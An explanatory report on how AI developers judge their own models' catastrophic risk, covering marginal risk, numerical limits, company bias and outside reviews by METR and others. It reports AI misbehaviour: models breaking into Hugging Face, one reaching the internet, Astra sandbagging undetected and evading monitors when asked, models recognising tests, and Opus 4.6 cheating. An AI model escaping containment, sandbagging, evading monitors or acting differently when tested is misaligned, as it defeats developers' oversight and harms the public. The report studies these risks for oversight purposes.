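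Verbal risk ratings are also hard to add up. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic separately rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". If one part of the total risk is low, the total can't be very low. He agrees with the final label, but mainly because he thinks the whole argument could be wrong. METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also examined this part of the report.

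### Absolute and marginal risk

All these levels refer to absolute risk, the total risk that a company's models pose after safeguards. A company's marginal risk, the risk its models add beyond what other developers' models already pose, can be far smaller.

Suppose two companies, A and B, have equally capable models, and a terrorist group needs only one of the models. If neither model is available, the chance of a successful attack is zero. If only one is available, the chance is 1% a year. If both are available, it rises to 1.1%, because the group can try one when the other refuses.

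Company A reasons that B's model is already out, so the risk would be 1% even without A's model, which adds only 0.1 percentage points. B reasons the same way about A. If each is willing to add as much as 0.2 points, both go ahead, and the public faces a risk of 1.1%. Together the companies take responsibility for only 0.2 points of that, because each attributes the remaining 0.9 to the other.

The discount depends on the attacker being able to use either model. If the danger is instead that a model sabotages the company that runs it, B's model does nothing to make A's less dangerous. Two independent risks of 1% give a total of 1.99%, and each company adds 0.99 percentage points. Marginal reasoning therefore changes the assessment of misuse risk much more than the assessment of this kind of misalignment risk.

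Anthropic defends marginal reasoning as a response to a collective action problem. Its earlier policy promised to bring the absolute risk of its models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The company now argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. In the example, if A withdrew, the risk would fall only from 1.1% to 1%.

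That fairly describes what A can achieve alone, but A and B could remove the whole risk if they both withdrew, and B may be selling its model partly because A is. Anthropic defines marginal analysis in terms of risks "unavoidably posed" by other systems, and people often dispute whether those risks are unavoidable. The company says that the situation it describes has not yet arisen. If it relies on this argument, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. It has also promised to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk.

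OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition should limit a race to the bottom, since OpenAI couldn't lower its safeguards to a careless competitor's level. However, the Safety Advisory Group also considers other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient in ordinary cases, and the framework doesn't attach the same conditions to those decisions.

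### What would "very low" have to mean?

Other industries have put numbers on tolerable risk. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, proposed a limit for major industrial sites in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). It would treat the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency was above 1 in 5,000 a year. The regulator based this limit on the risk people had been willing to tolerate from the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames.

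OpenAI's governance framework starts at almost exactly fifty deaths, so the limit is a convenient test. Suppose a developer describes the yearly chance that its model contributes to an event with that many deaths as "very low".

| If "very low" means | Compared with the British limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 a year | Five times the limit | Fails |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | Half the limit | Passes |
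| 1 in 1,000,000 a year | One two-hundredth of the limit | Passes |

All three levels could reasonably be called "very low" in ordinary speech, but a chemical plant at the first level would be breaking the limit. The other two levels are below the limit, which means only that the risk is not intolerable. A British operator would still have to reduce it further wherever that is reasonably practicable.

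The comparison favors the developer in some ways. The British limit applies to one site, while a widely available model can affect people everywhere. If ten developers each created an independent risk of 1 in 10,000, each would meet the limit, but their combined risk would be about 1 in 1,000, which would exceed it.

The limit also applies to accidents much smaller than a pandemic. An accident that kills 50 people once in 5,000 years causes an average of 0.01 deaths a year. An event that kills a million people would have the same average if it happened once in 100 million years. By that standard, a developer whose "very low" meant one in a million a year would exceed the limit by a factor of a hundred. A stated likelihood therefore means little unless the developer also says what event it refers to. Averages aren't the only way to compare disasters, and many people would want an even stricter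 limit for the largest ones.

### The case for and against a numerical limit

Companies have real reasons for stating acceptable risk in words rather than numbers. An engineer assessing a chemical plant can look up how often valves stick and tanks leak, but nobody has similar records for AI models helping with biological attacks. To estimate the chance of accidents that had never happened, nuclear engineers combined the failure rates of individual parts. That method is harder to apply to AI because attackers look for ways around safeguards, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

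Experts also disagree about which events to include in the calculation. Anthropic's misalignment argument covers eight ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as planting hidden weaknesses in code or poisoning the training data of later models. thezvi objects that ruling out those eight does not rule out everything else. A probability based only on the eight would be too low if a model could also contribute to a catastrophe in some other way.

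A risk figure can also be falsely precise, as the example of the missing filters shows. Suppose a company publishes a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 a year, which assumes that its filters work everywhere. If there is a 5% chance that they are off somewhere, and the risk in that case is 1 in 10,000, then the overall risk is about 1 in 170,000, roughly six times the published figure. Most of that risk comes from the possibility that the company is mistaken about its own systems. The published figure would look scientific but mostly reflect the company's confidence that it hadn't overlooked anything.

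Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold margin between its tests and the level of AI ability it feared. It dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to show what the margin should be.

These are good arguments for distrusting an estimate, but weaker arguments against stating a limit. A company can decide that it won't accept more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a given disaster before anyone knows how to measure that chance, just as a patient can decide how much surgical risk to accept before the surgeon examines her. The missing accident records make it hard to tell whether the model meets that limit.

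A verbal level requires that judgement too. Whoever moved misalignment from "very low" to "low" had to believe that "low" meant more risk but was still acceptable. Those beliefs imply at least a rough range, which readers can't challenge unless they know it. The company could publish the range along with the assumptions that matter most, such as whether the filters were on. Outside experts could then give their own ranges, and it would be useful to know if these differed widely.

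The companies already accept rough numbers elsewhere, even for things that are not easy to measure. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress, and OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

The more serious difficulty is that companies might not have the evidence to show that they meet a strict limit. If a regulator set the limit at one in a million a year, no existing test could show that a frontier model was below it. The regulator would have to refuse every frontier model or approve some on expert judgement. The companies already rely on expert judgement, but under a published limit they would at least have to say how much risk they thought they were accepting.

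## How does judging its own case affect a company's judgement?

Most of the experts who judge whether a model is safe enough work for the company that wants to release it. They can be honest and careful and still underestimate the risk. They can also estimate it correctly and accept too much of it, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

### Where the pressure acts

Confirmation bias is the habit of checking unwelcome evidence more strictly than welcome evidence. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical chat model runs its trial. If the novices with access to the model do badly, the team writing the safety case will probably accept the result. If those novices do well, somebody will ask whether one of them had worked in a laboratory, and the team may run the trial again.

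Repeating a doubtful trial is good science, but a team that repeats trials only after bad results is more likely to clear a dangerous model, even if nobody on the team lies. If a trial detects a dangerous model 80% of the time, a team that runs it once will wrongly clear the model 20% of the time. A team that repeats the trial whenever the model fails, and accepts a pass on the second attempt, will wrongly clear it 36% of the time.

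The company also chooses the tests, and sometimes it has to pick a substitute because no good test exists. OpenAI, for example, has no definitive way to measure how long a model can work on its own, so it relies on proxies and on the opinion of its staff. If several tests are defensible, a company can pick one that its model passes, and outsiders who see only that test can't tell that it did so.

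A company can also weaken a numerical limit by deciding which models it covers. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives an example from xAI. Its author, Gallagher, writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that has accused several developers of breaking their own rules. By Gallagher's account, xAI's framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model scored 49%, just under the limit.

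Release dates and competition give a company reason to prefer some conclusions about its own systems over others. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting those capabilities could have forced a slowdown while competitors kept building. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. His account is good evidence that the pressure existed, since he had little reason to invent it, but weaker evidence that it had no effect, since the people under pressure included his own colleagues.

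Finally, a company can change a rule that gets in its way. Companies avoiding their own rules would likely produce the pattern of weakening that Zhu found, but so could companies that promised too much at the start.

### A release worth $2 billion

A company might accept too much risk even if it estimated the risk perfectly. Suppose a release is worth $2 billion to the company, but the model might cause a catastrophe with $1 trillion of harm. The company would bear only 5% of that harm, or $50 billion, through lawsuits and lost business.

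If the chance of catastrophe is p, the company expects to gain 2 − 50p billion dollars, which is positive whenever p is below 4%. With all the harm counted, the expected gain is 2 − 1,000p billion dollars, which is positive only when p is below 0.2%.

| Chance of catastrophe | Company's expected gain | Expected gain counting all the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1.95 billion | $1 billion |
| 1% | $1.5 billion | −$8 billion |
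| 3% | $0.5 billion | −$28 billion |
| 5% | −$0.5 billion | −$48 billion |

At any risk between 0.2% and 4%, the company profits from a release that is expected to do more harm than good overall. Bias makes this worse, because a company could sincerely adopt the 0.2% limit, underestimate a true risk of 1% as 0.1%, and release the model believing it had been cautious.

The example leaves out what users gain, which is a serious omission. If the release were worth $40 billion to everyone together, including the company's $2 billion, the limit counting all the harm would rise to 4% and the conflict would disappear, because the company would receive 5% of the benefit and bear 5% of the harm. So the problem arises when a developer's share of the benefits is larger than its share of the harm. Developers can reasonably reply that their customers get most of the benefits, though many of the people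 who would suffer in a pandemic never use the product.

Most real decisions are also about when to release a model. Suppose a month's delay would cut the risk from 1% to 0.5%. The company's expected loss would fall by $250 million, and everyone's by $5 billion. Even a company that ignored everyone else's interests would therefore accept the delay if it cost $100 million, but it would refuse if the delay cost $1 billion.

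Rivals make delay more expensive, and may also make it less useful if one of them would soon release an equally dangerous model. The example also treats a catastrophe as a sum of money, but the executives who approve a model would suffer in the worst disasters along with everybody else. That gives them a reason for caution that doesn't appear in the company's accounts.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

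Developers have good reasons to revise a framework. They wrote the first ones before anyone knew how to test for most dangerous abilities, and they learn the most about a threshold as their models approach it. An honest company and a biased one would both tend to change the rules around that time, so a weaker rule doesn't show which kind of company wrote it. Better evidence is whether the company's stated reason explains all the changes, and whether the company ever settles a doubtful question against its own interests.

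Anthropic rewrote its safety policy on 24 February 2026 and explained the rewrite at length. The old policy committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Many people took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Version 3.0 removed that language and turned some of the most expensive safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry.

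The promise always had an exception. According to GovAI, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any competitor that had passed, or would soon pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Version 3.0 also starts from a lower level of future safeguards, which Anthropic will raise if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. Previously, Anthropic started from a high level, which it might lower if competitors did less. If a competitor's safeguards are more effective, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match them, provided it can do so at a similar cost.

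Anthropic mainly argued that stopping alone would hand the lead to less careful developers. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued, as Karnofsky did, that the old policy had discouraged candour about thresholds.

GovAI's researchers disliked the rewrite at first but later came to support it. They thought Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option. They thought using the exception would tempt Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and the company kept all its existing safeguards.

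Critics objected that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding. Two of these critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Gallagher largely agrees with Anthropic that a rule applying to only one company cannot last, but concludes that companies should not write the rules.

The collective-action argument seems right about the pause, and it explains the biggest change in the policy but not some of the smaller ones. GovAI points out that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, or required board approval before deploying models above a certain level of ability. Neither commitment would have let a rival overtake Anthropic.

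The timing of another change also looks convenient. Version 3.0 removed the threshold for a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher, which Anthropic had struggled to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6 earlier that month. It kept only a higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The old threshold required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks, which wouldn't have stopped it from keeping up with its competitors. But its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and its new risk reports include some of what an affirmative case would have, so the public may have lost little.

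If the old policy discouraged candour, Anthropic should have become more willing to admit danger once doing so had milder consequences. The company did admit more danger in its August risk report, but its models' recent break-ins were enough to explain that, and by then it had raised its threshold for novel weapons. The policy rewrite is about equally consistent with an honest revision and a self-serving one.

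### Two disputed releases

OpenAI and Google each faced a dispute that same month over a model they had just released. OpenAI's dispute was over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing it without the safeguards against misalignment that the company's own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the group argued that OpenAI had also broken the law.

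The dispute is about one row of a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The safeguards listed for High cybersecurity include protection against a misaligned model during large-scale internal use, with no further condition. In the next column, which describes the danger, OpenAI explains that a model able to get past sandboxes and monitors could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk.

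OpenAI concluded that the safeguards are meant to address that danger, so a model needs them only if it can also work on its own for long periods. The company found, through proxy tests and its Safety Advisory Group, that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and set out its interpretation in the safety report it published with the model.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. It also said OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy when an earlier, weaker model already led the benchmarks for autonomous work.

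OpenAI's reading explains the reference to autonomy, but the critics' reading fits the text better. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a lack of autonomy among the arguments staff can use to show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm. That suggests staff were supposed to cite a lack of autonomy when showing that the safeguards were sufficient, not to decide that the model needed no safeguards.

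Nobody outside OpenAI could settle the question before the release. California's attorney general could take the company to court afterwards, but the office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Gallagher gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, or 0.05% of the value of the hypothetical $2 billion release. OpenAI had written an unclear rule and interpreted it in its own favour when the other reading would have been expensive. That is some evidence of bias, although a company that had just drafted the table badly might have done the same.

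Google's dispute was about Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February it released an updated Deep Think that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

According to Gallagher, the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had done further tests and found the model safe to launch. A week after the launch, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model. If so, people used an unannounced frontier model for seven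 days while Google cited an older model's evaluations.

A jump from 31.1% to 84.6% is hard to call immaterial. But Google may have run every test it promised and only failed to publish the results, and the inference about the underlying model comes from one side of the dispute. Outsiders can read the rule in the GPT-5.3-Codex case and argue about what it means, but to assess Deep Think they would need to know which model was running and when Google tested it. Google could settle that by publishing two dates and a model name. Until it does, we can't tell from this episode whether its judgement was biased.

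### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's framework is stricter about models at the Critical level, requiring the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. This rule became relevant when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Several experts quoted in Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, thought those models were already Critical.

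A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in two ways. It can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the definition covered the July attack, but acknowledged it was unclear whether the flaws the models used met the "all severity levels" condition. That condition applies only to the first route. For the second, the argument would be over whether Hugging Face counted as well defended and whether the attack was new.

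OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about this. On 7 August it wrote that it had assessed its earlier models as High, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack. But it could not rule out that Astra, a newer model that had no part in the attack, was Critical. It paused the work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue.

Eleven days later the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had written in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. An update was also necessary because the existing version didn't specify what safeguards a Critical model would need. The rewrite therefore wasn't necessarily self-interested, though it looks that way because the framework was about to stop the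 company's most valuable product.

OpenAI did not finish the rewrite before it released Astra on 3 September, and on 28 September it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. So it released Astra under the old published rule, without weakening it first, and decided for itself what the missing standard should be.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) both designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release, so Astra was never officially Critical while still waiting for safeguards. This may be innocent, since OpenAI had been testing the model and strengthening its protections at the same time. But a company that controls both the date of the designation and the standard for ending the halt can comply with a rule that requires a halt without ever stopping completely.

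OpenAI settled the doubt about GPT-5.3-Codex in its own favour, but it settled the doubt about Astra against itself by designating the model Critical. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blogger's analysis of the model's safety documentation, reports that outside testers from the security firm Irregular saw no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets, and that it solved none of their seven hardest challenges. Both routes to Critical mention hardened systems, so OpenAI could have used those results to argue that Astra fell short. Instead it relied on its own experts, who had seen Astra break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system.

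OpenAI may have had other motives for the "Critical" rating. The rating also signals to customers that a model is unusually powerful, and after July few people would have believed a lower one. Even so, the rating brought extra safeguards and scrutiny that OpenAI could probably have avoided.

OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards were sufficient is harder to assess. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI did not say what percentage would have been too low. The company also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a very difficult task. Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

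OpenAI treated the sudden fall to zero as evidence that Astra was better aligned. The blogger argues in *GPT-6 Astra* that the fall is alarming, because a model that recognised the trap would also leave it alone. In another set of tests, Astra identified the situation as a test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. One reader objected that such critics would have treated any result as bad news. The blogger replied that a fall of up to about 50% to 75% would have been reassuring, but specified this only after seeing the result. Confirmation bias can affect critics as well as companies, and both would be more persuasive if they said before a test what results would change their minds.

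OpenAI published some unwelcome findings. Its *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra, reported that the model was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra could deliberately perform badly without being detected when testers asked it to, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. A team that only wanted to justify the release would have had good reason to leave this out. But OpenAI still had to decide how much the weakness mattered, and it released the model.

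### Restraints and voluntary pauses

Reputation can raise the 5% share of harm in the invented example, because customers and governments may turn against a company that behaves recklessly. Reputation has the most effect when the company has made a clear promise and outsiders can see whether it kept it. GovAI worries that this pressure on Anthropic weakened in February. Deploying a model in breach of a promise to pause would have caused an outcry, whereas admitting a high risk in a report and defending the release probably won't.

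Liability also lowers a company's limit, but a company can't pay more than it is worth. If the law made the company in the example pay for all the harm it caused, and the company was worth $200 billion, it could pay for only a fifth of a $1 trillion disaster. Its limit would fall from 4% to 1%, which is still five times what it would be if the company counted all the harm.

Staff can also restrain a company, since it can't easily replace experienced researchers who object to a decision or leave. But management decides how much influence staff have. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denies disbanding its Preparedness team and says the team still exists. When outsiders can't agree on whether an internal check still exists, they can't easily tell how strong it is.

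Companies have also slowed down when doing so set back their own research. In *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Axios described OpenAI's August slowdown as possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns. OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The company held back its largest training run until 28 August.

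OpenAI stopped again from 20 September to 1 October, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It disclosed this in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

These pauses are evidence that commercial pressure doesn't always decide what a company does. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI fully considers harm to other people, because both followed failures of its own containment. An escaped model may damage the developer's systems, expose it to lawsuits and bring in regulators, so even a selfish company would want to fix the problem before continuing.

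The blogger also doubts that short pauses achieve much. OpenAI began training another model on 28 August, and within about a week the model outperformed everything the company had built before. If a developer can gain that much in a week, it can quickly make up for a two-week pause, but it also gives up more progress with each week it pauses.

Anthropic's delay is more informative. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

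In November Anthropic chose to slow down alone, although in February it had refused to promise that it would. It probably wouldn't have done this if it had dropped the promise only to avoid ever losing time to competitors. The delay therefore makes the honest explanation of the February rewrite more believable, at least for the promise to pause. But a six-week delay may do Anthropic little harm, and smaller-scale research continues during it. A delay long enough for a competitor to take the lead would be a stronger test, and the February policy leaves Anthropic free to refuse one.

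## What have outside reviewers found in the companies' safety arguments?

Outsiders have reviewed a handful of developers' arguments that their models are safe. METR published three reviews of Anthropic's arguments between October 2025 and May 2026. It agreed each time that the risk was low but became more critical of the reasoning, and in May it concluded that Anthropic had not given enough evidence. A separate group reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case and found that it left basic terms undefined.

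A reviewer can believe a model is safe and still think the company has failed to show it. Weak reasoning matters even when the conclusion is right, because the company may reason the same way about its next model, which could be more dangerous.

### The pilot review of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic wrote its first sabotage risk report, on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, in the summer of 2025. Sabotage here means actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but not negligible. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks and couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them. It also thought the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

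Little depended on the outcome of the review, because Anthropic (2025) had already decided that Opus 4 was below the threshold at which its policy would require such an argument. The company treated the review as a trial run for possible future accountability.

METR received a draft of Anthropic's report on 20 August and published its review on 28 October. A small team read the unredacted report, along with a critique by Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it wanted to rely on, for example that nobody had seen the model deliberately perform badly on tests. To check Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. It managed only one interview and found no substantial inconsistencies.

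A question from METR led Anthropic to correct a claim about its training. Developers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to hide them instead of dropping them. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, so it revised parts of the report.

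METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Its main objection was that Anthropic had concluded too much from Opus 4's difficulty hiding its reasoning on complex tasks. Recognising a test might be simple enough for the model to do without written reasoning. Opus 4 could then behave well because it was being tested, and its written reasoning would not show this. METR thought this unlikely, based on experience with earlier models and on Opus 4's limited abilities, but the possibility still reduced its trust in Anthropic's tests of the model's goals.

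An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones. METR calls an issue significant if it creates real uncertainty about a claim without affecting the main conclusion. The published review listed 9 minor issues and 3 significant ones. Some of these were new, so METR had dropped more than 11 of the original 23 issues.

Anthropic wrote that the drafting and the two reviews, one by METR and one internal, led it to revise its threat models substantially and supported training changes meant to make a model's reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. The company didn't endorse every concern, but its account is good evidence that a review can influence how a company trains its models as well as what it writes about them.

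### Claude Opus 4.6

The next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, mattered more because Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. As planned, Anthropic published the report shortly after launching the model, on 10 February, and METR began its official review the next day.

METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points and sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR then published a review of each version. METR (2026) recommends reading the review of the original version, since that was the report Anthropic first gave METR.

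In both reviews, METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was less satisfied with how Anthropic reached that conclusion, as it explained in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version of the report.

One of METR's objections was that many of Anthropic's tests for dangerous goals used invented scenarios, which METR expected models could recognise as artificial. METR did not know how often Opus 4.6 did so, or whether it behaved differently when it did, so it found the good results not very informative. It also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, so there might be more. In its own measurements, METR caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models for cheating in exactly the same way.

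METR therefore marked itself "uncertain" about one of the four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. It could still accept the overall conclusion because the other claims give separate reasons to think the risk is low. Even if Opus 4.6 could hide such goals, its training probably hadn't produced them, and Anthropic's monitoring and security would have made them difficult to act on.

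METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. The company relied mostly on a small survey of its own staff, and that survey later became the main subject of METR's May review.

Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR in private correspondence that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

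Anthropic's revisions resolved two significant issues and six minor ones. METR had objected that Anthropic traced dangerous goals mainly to reinforcement learning, although other stages of training could plausibly produce them too. It had also asked Anthropic to specify, ideally in testable claims, what abilities a model would need to carry out sabotage. METR dropped both objections after reading the new version.

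Anthropic would have needed new experiments to address several of the remaining objections. For example, METR wanted it to train a model to hide its reasoning and see how good it became at this. Anthropic had six days between receiving the draft review and returning its revised report, which was enough time to improve an explanation but probably not to run such experiments. A review that begins after launch can therefore clarify an argument much more easily than it can supply missing evidence.

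### A survey of sixteen employees

METR's harshest verdict concerned a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued there that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The argument had roughly four steps:

1. Opus 4.6 cannot easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It therefore isn't close to fully automating AI research.
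3. AI research is an early indicator for other fields, so the model isn't close to automating those either.
4. The risk from automated research is therefore very low.

Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they could no longer show its limits. The company's evidence for the first step was mainly a survey asking 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could fill an entry-level research job within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Three answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

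METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several flaws in this survey. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%. Even if all 16 employees had chosen "unlikely" immediately, the survey could not have shown whether they put the chance at 1% or 45%.

Anthropic also followed up only with the people whose answers implied more danger. This checking is one-sided, like repeating a trial only when the model fails it. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

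The wording may have influenced the answers too. Employees read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold. The key question appeared under a heading about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted that employees could judge the matter well even with neutral wording, because it had run controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity and found surveys on the subject unreliable.

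The later steps also had problems. METR thought AI research was probably an early indicator for other fields, but Anthropic hadn't argued for this. And a model could be dangerous without fully automating AI research. If AI wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress might still speed up enormously.

METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's report did not "adequately support its conclusion". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion largely for reasons that Anthropic had not given. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating an important field of research.

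METR's questions also revealed a counting error. One of the five employees had never directly answered whether the model met the threshold, even after the follow-up. METR wanted Anthropic to report that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one did not answer directly. It expected Anthropic to make this correction, so it removed that significant issue, and one minor issue, from its updated review. The main verdict did not change.

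METR began work on this section on 6 March and finished both versions on 27 April, which is not long for a careful review. By the time it published them in May, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the review does not apply to it.

### The weapons sections and the August report

METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons, saying it lacked the relevant expertise. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has published a report on one of Anthropic's recent risk reports, which describes one way an outsider could assess this kind of risk. The outsider would see all the non-public data behind the company's conclusion, ask follow-up questions and then publish its own view. A reviewer with that data could notice an error like the one in the survey without waiting for the company to mention it.

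Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August 2026 risk report, but thezvi notes that it had not. He thinks it should request one next time.

thezvi had only the public text, but he found a possible flaw in Anthropic's formula for misalignment risk, which treats the chance of hidden misalignment and the share of harm the safeguards miss as separate factors. He objects that if severe, widespread misalignment existed, the company must already have failed to detect it, so its other safeguards would probably fail too.

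As an invented example, suppose the chance of hidden misalignment is 1% and the safeguards normally fail 20% of the time. Multiplying the two gives a 0.2% chance of both. But if the safeguards would fail 80% of the time when misalignment had escaped notice, the correct figure is 0.8%, four times as high. A reviewer therefore needs to ask whether the safeguards would still work if the company had been wrong about the model, though the objection doesn't show that Anthropic's level was wrong.

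### Google DeepMind's case on scheming

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. The case covered the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. The core of the argument is short:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and it also needs situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and the setting it operates in.
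2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks enough of at least one of these abilities.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The conclusion follows if the first two steps are true. Google DeepMind supported the first with published research and its own threat analysis, and the second with tests.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London examined this argument. Each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with them.

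The reviewers used a method called Assurance 2.0. They separated the case into claims, the arguments connecting them and the supporting evidence, then looked for defeaters, or reasons for doubt, at every step. They also tried to build counter-cases, arguments for the opposite conclusion. Under this method, a reviewer should be fully confident in a case only when no credible doubt remains that could change the result.

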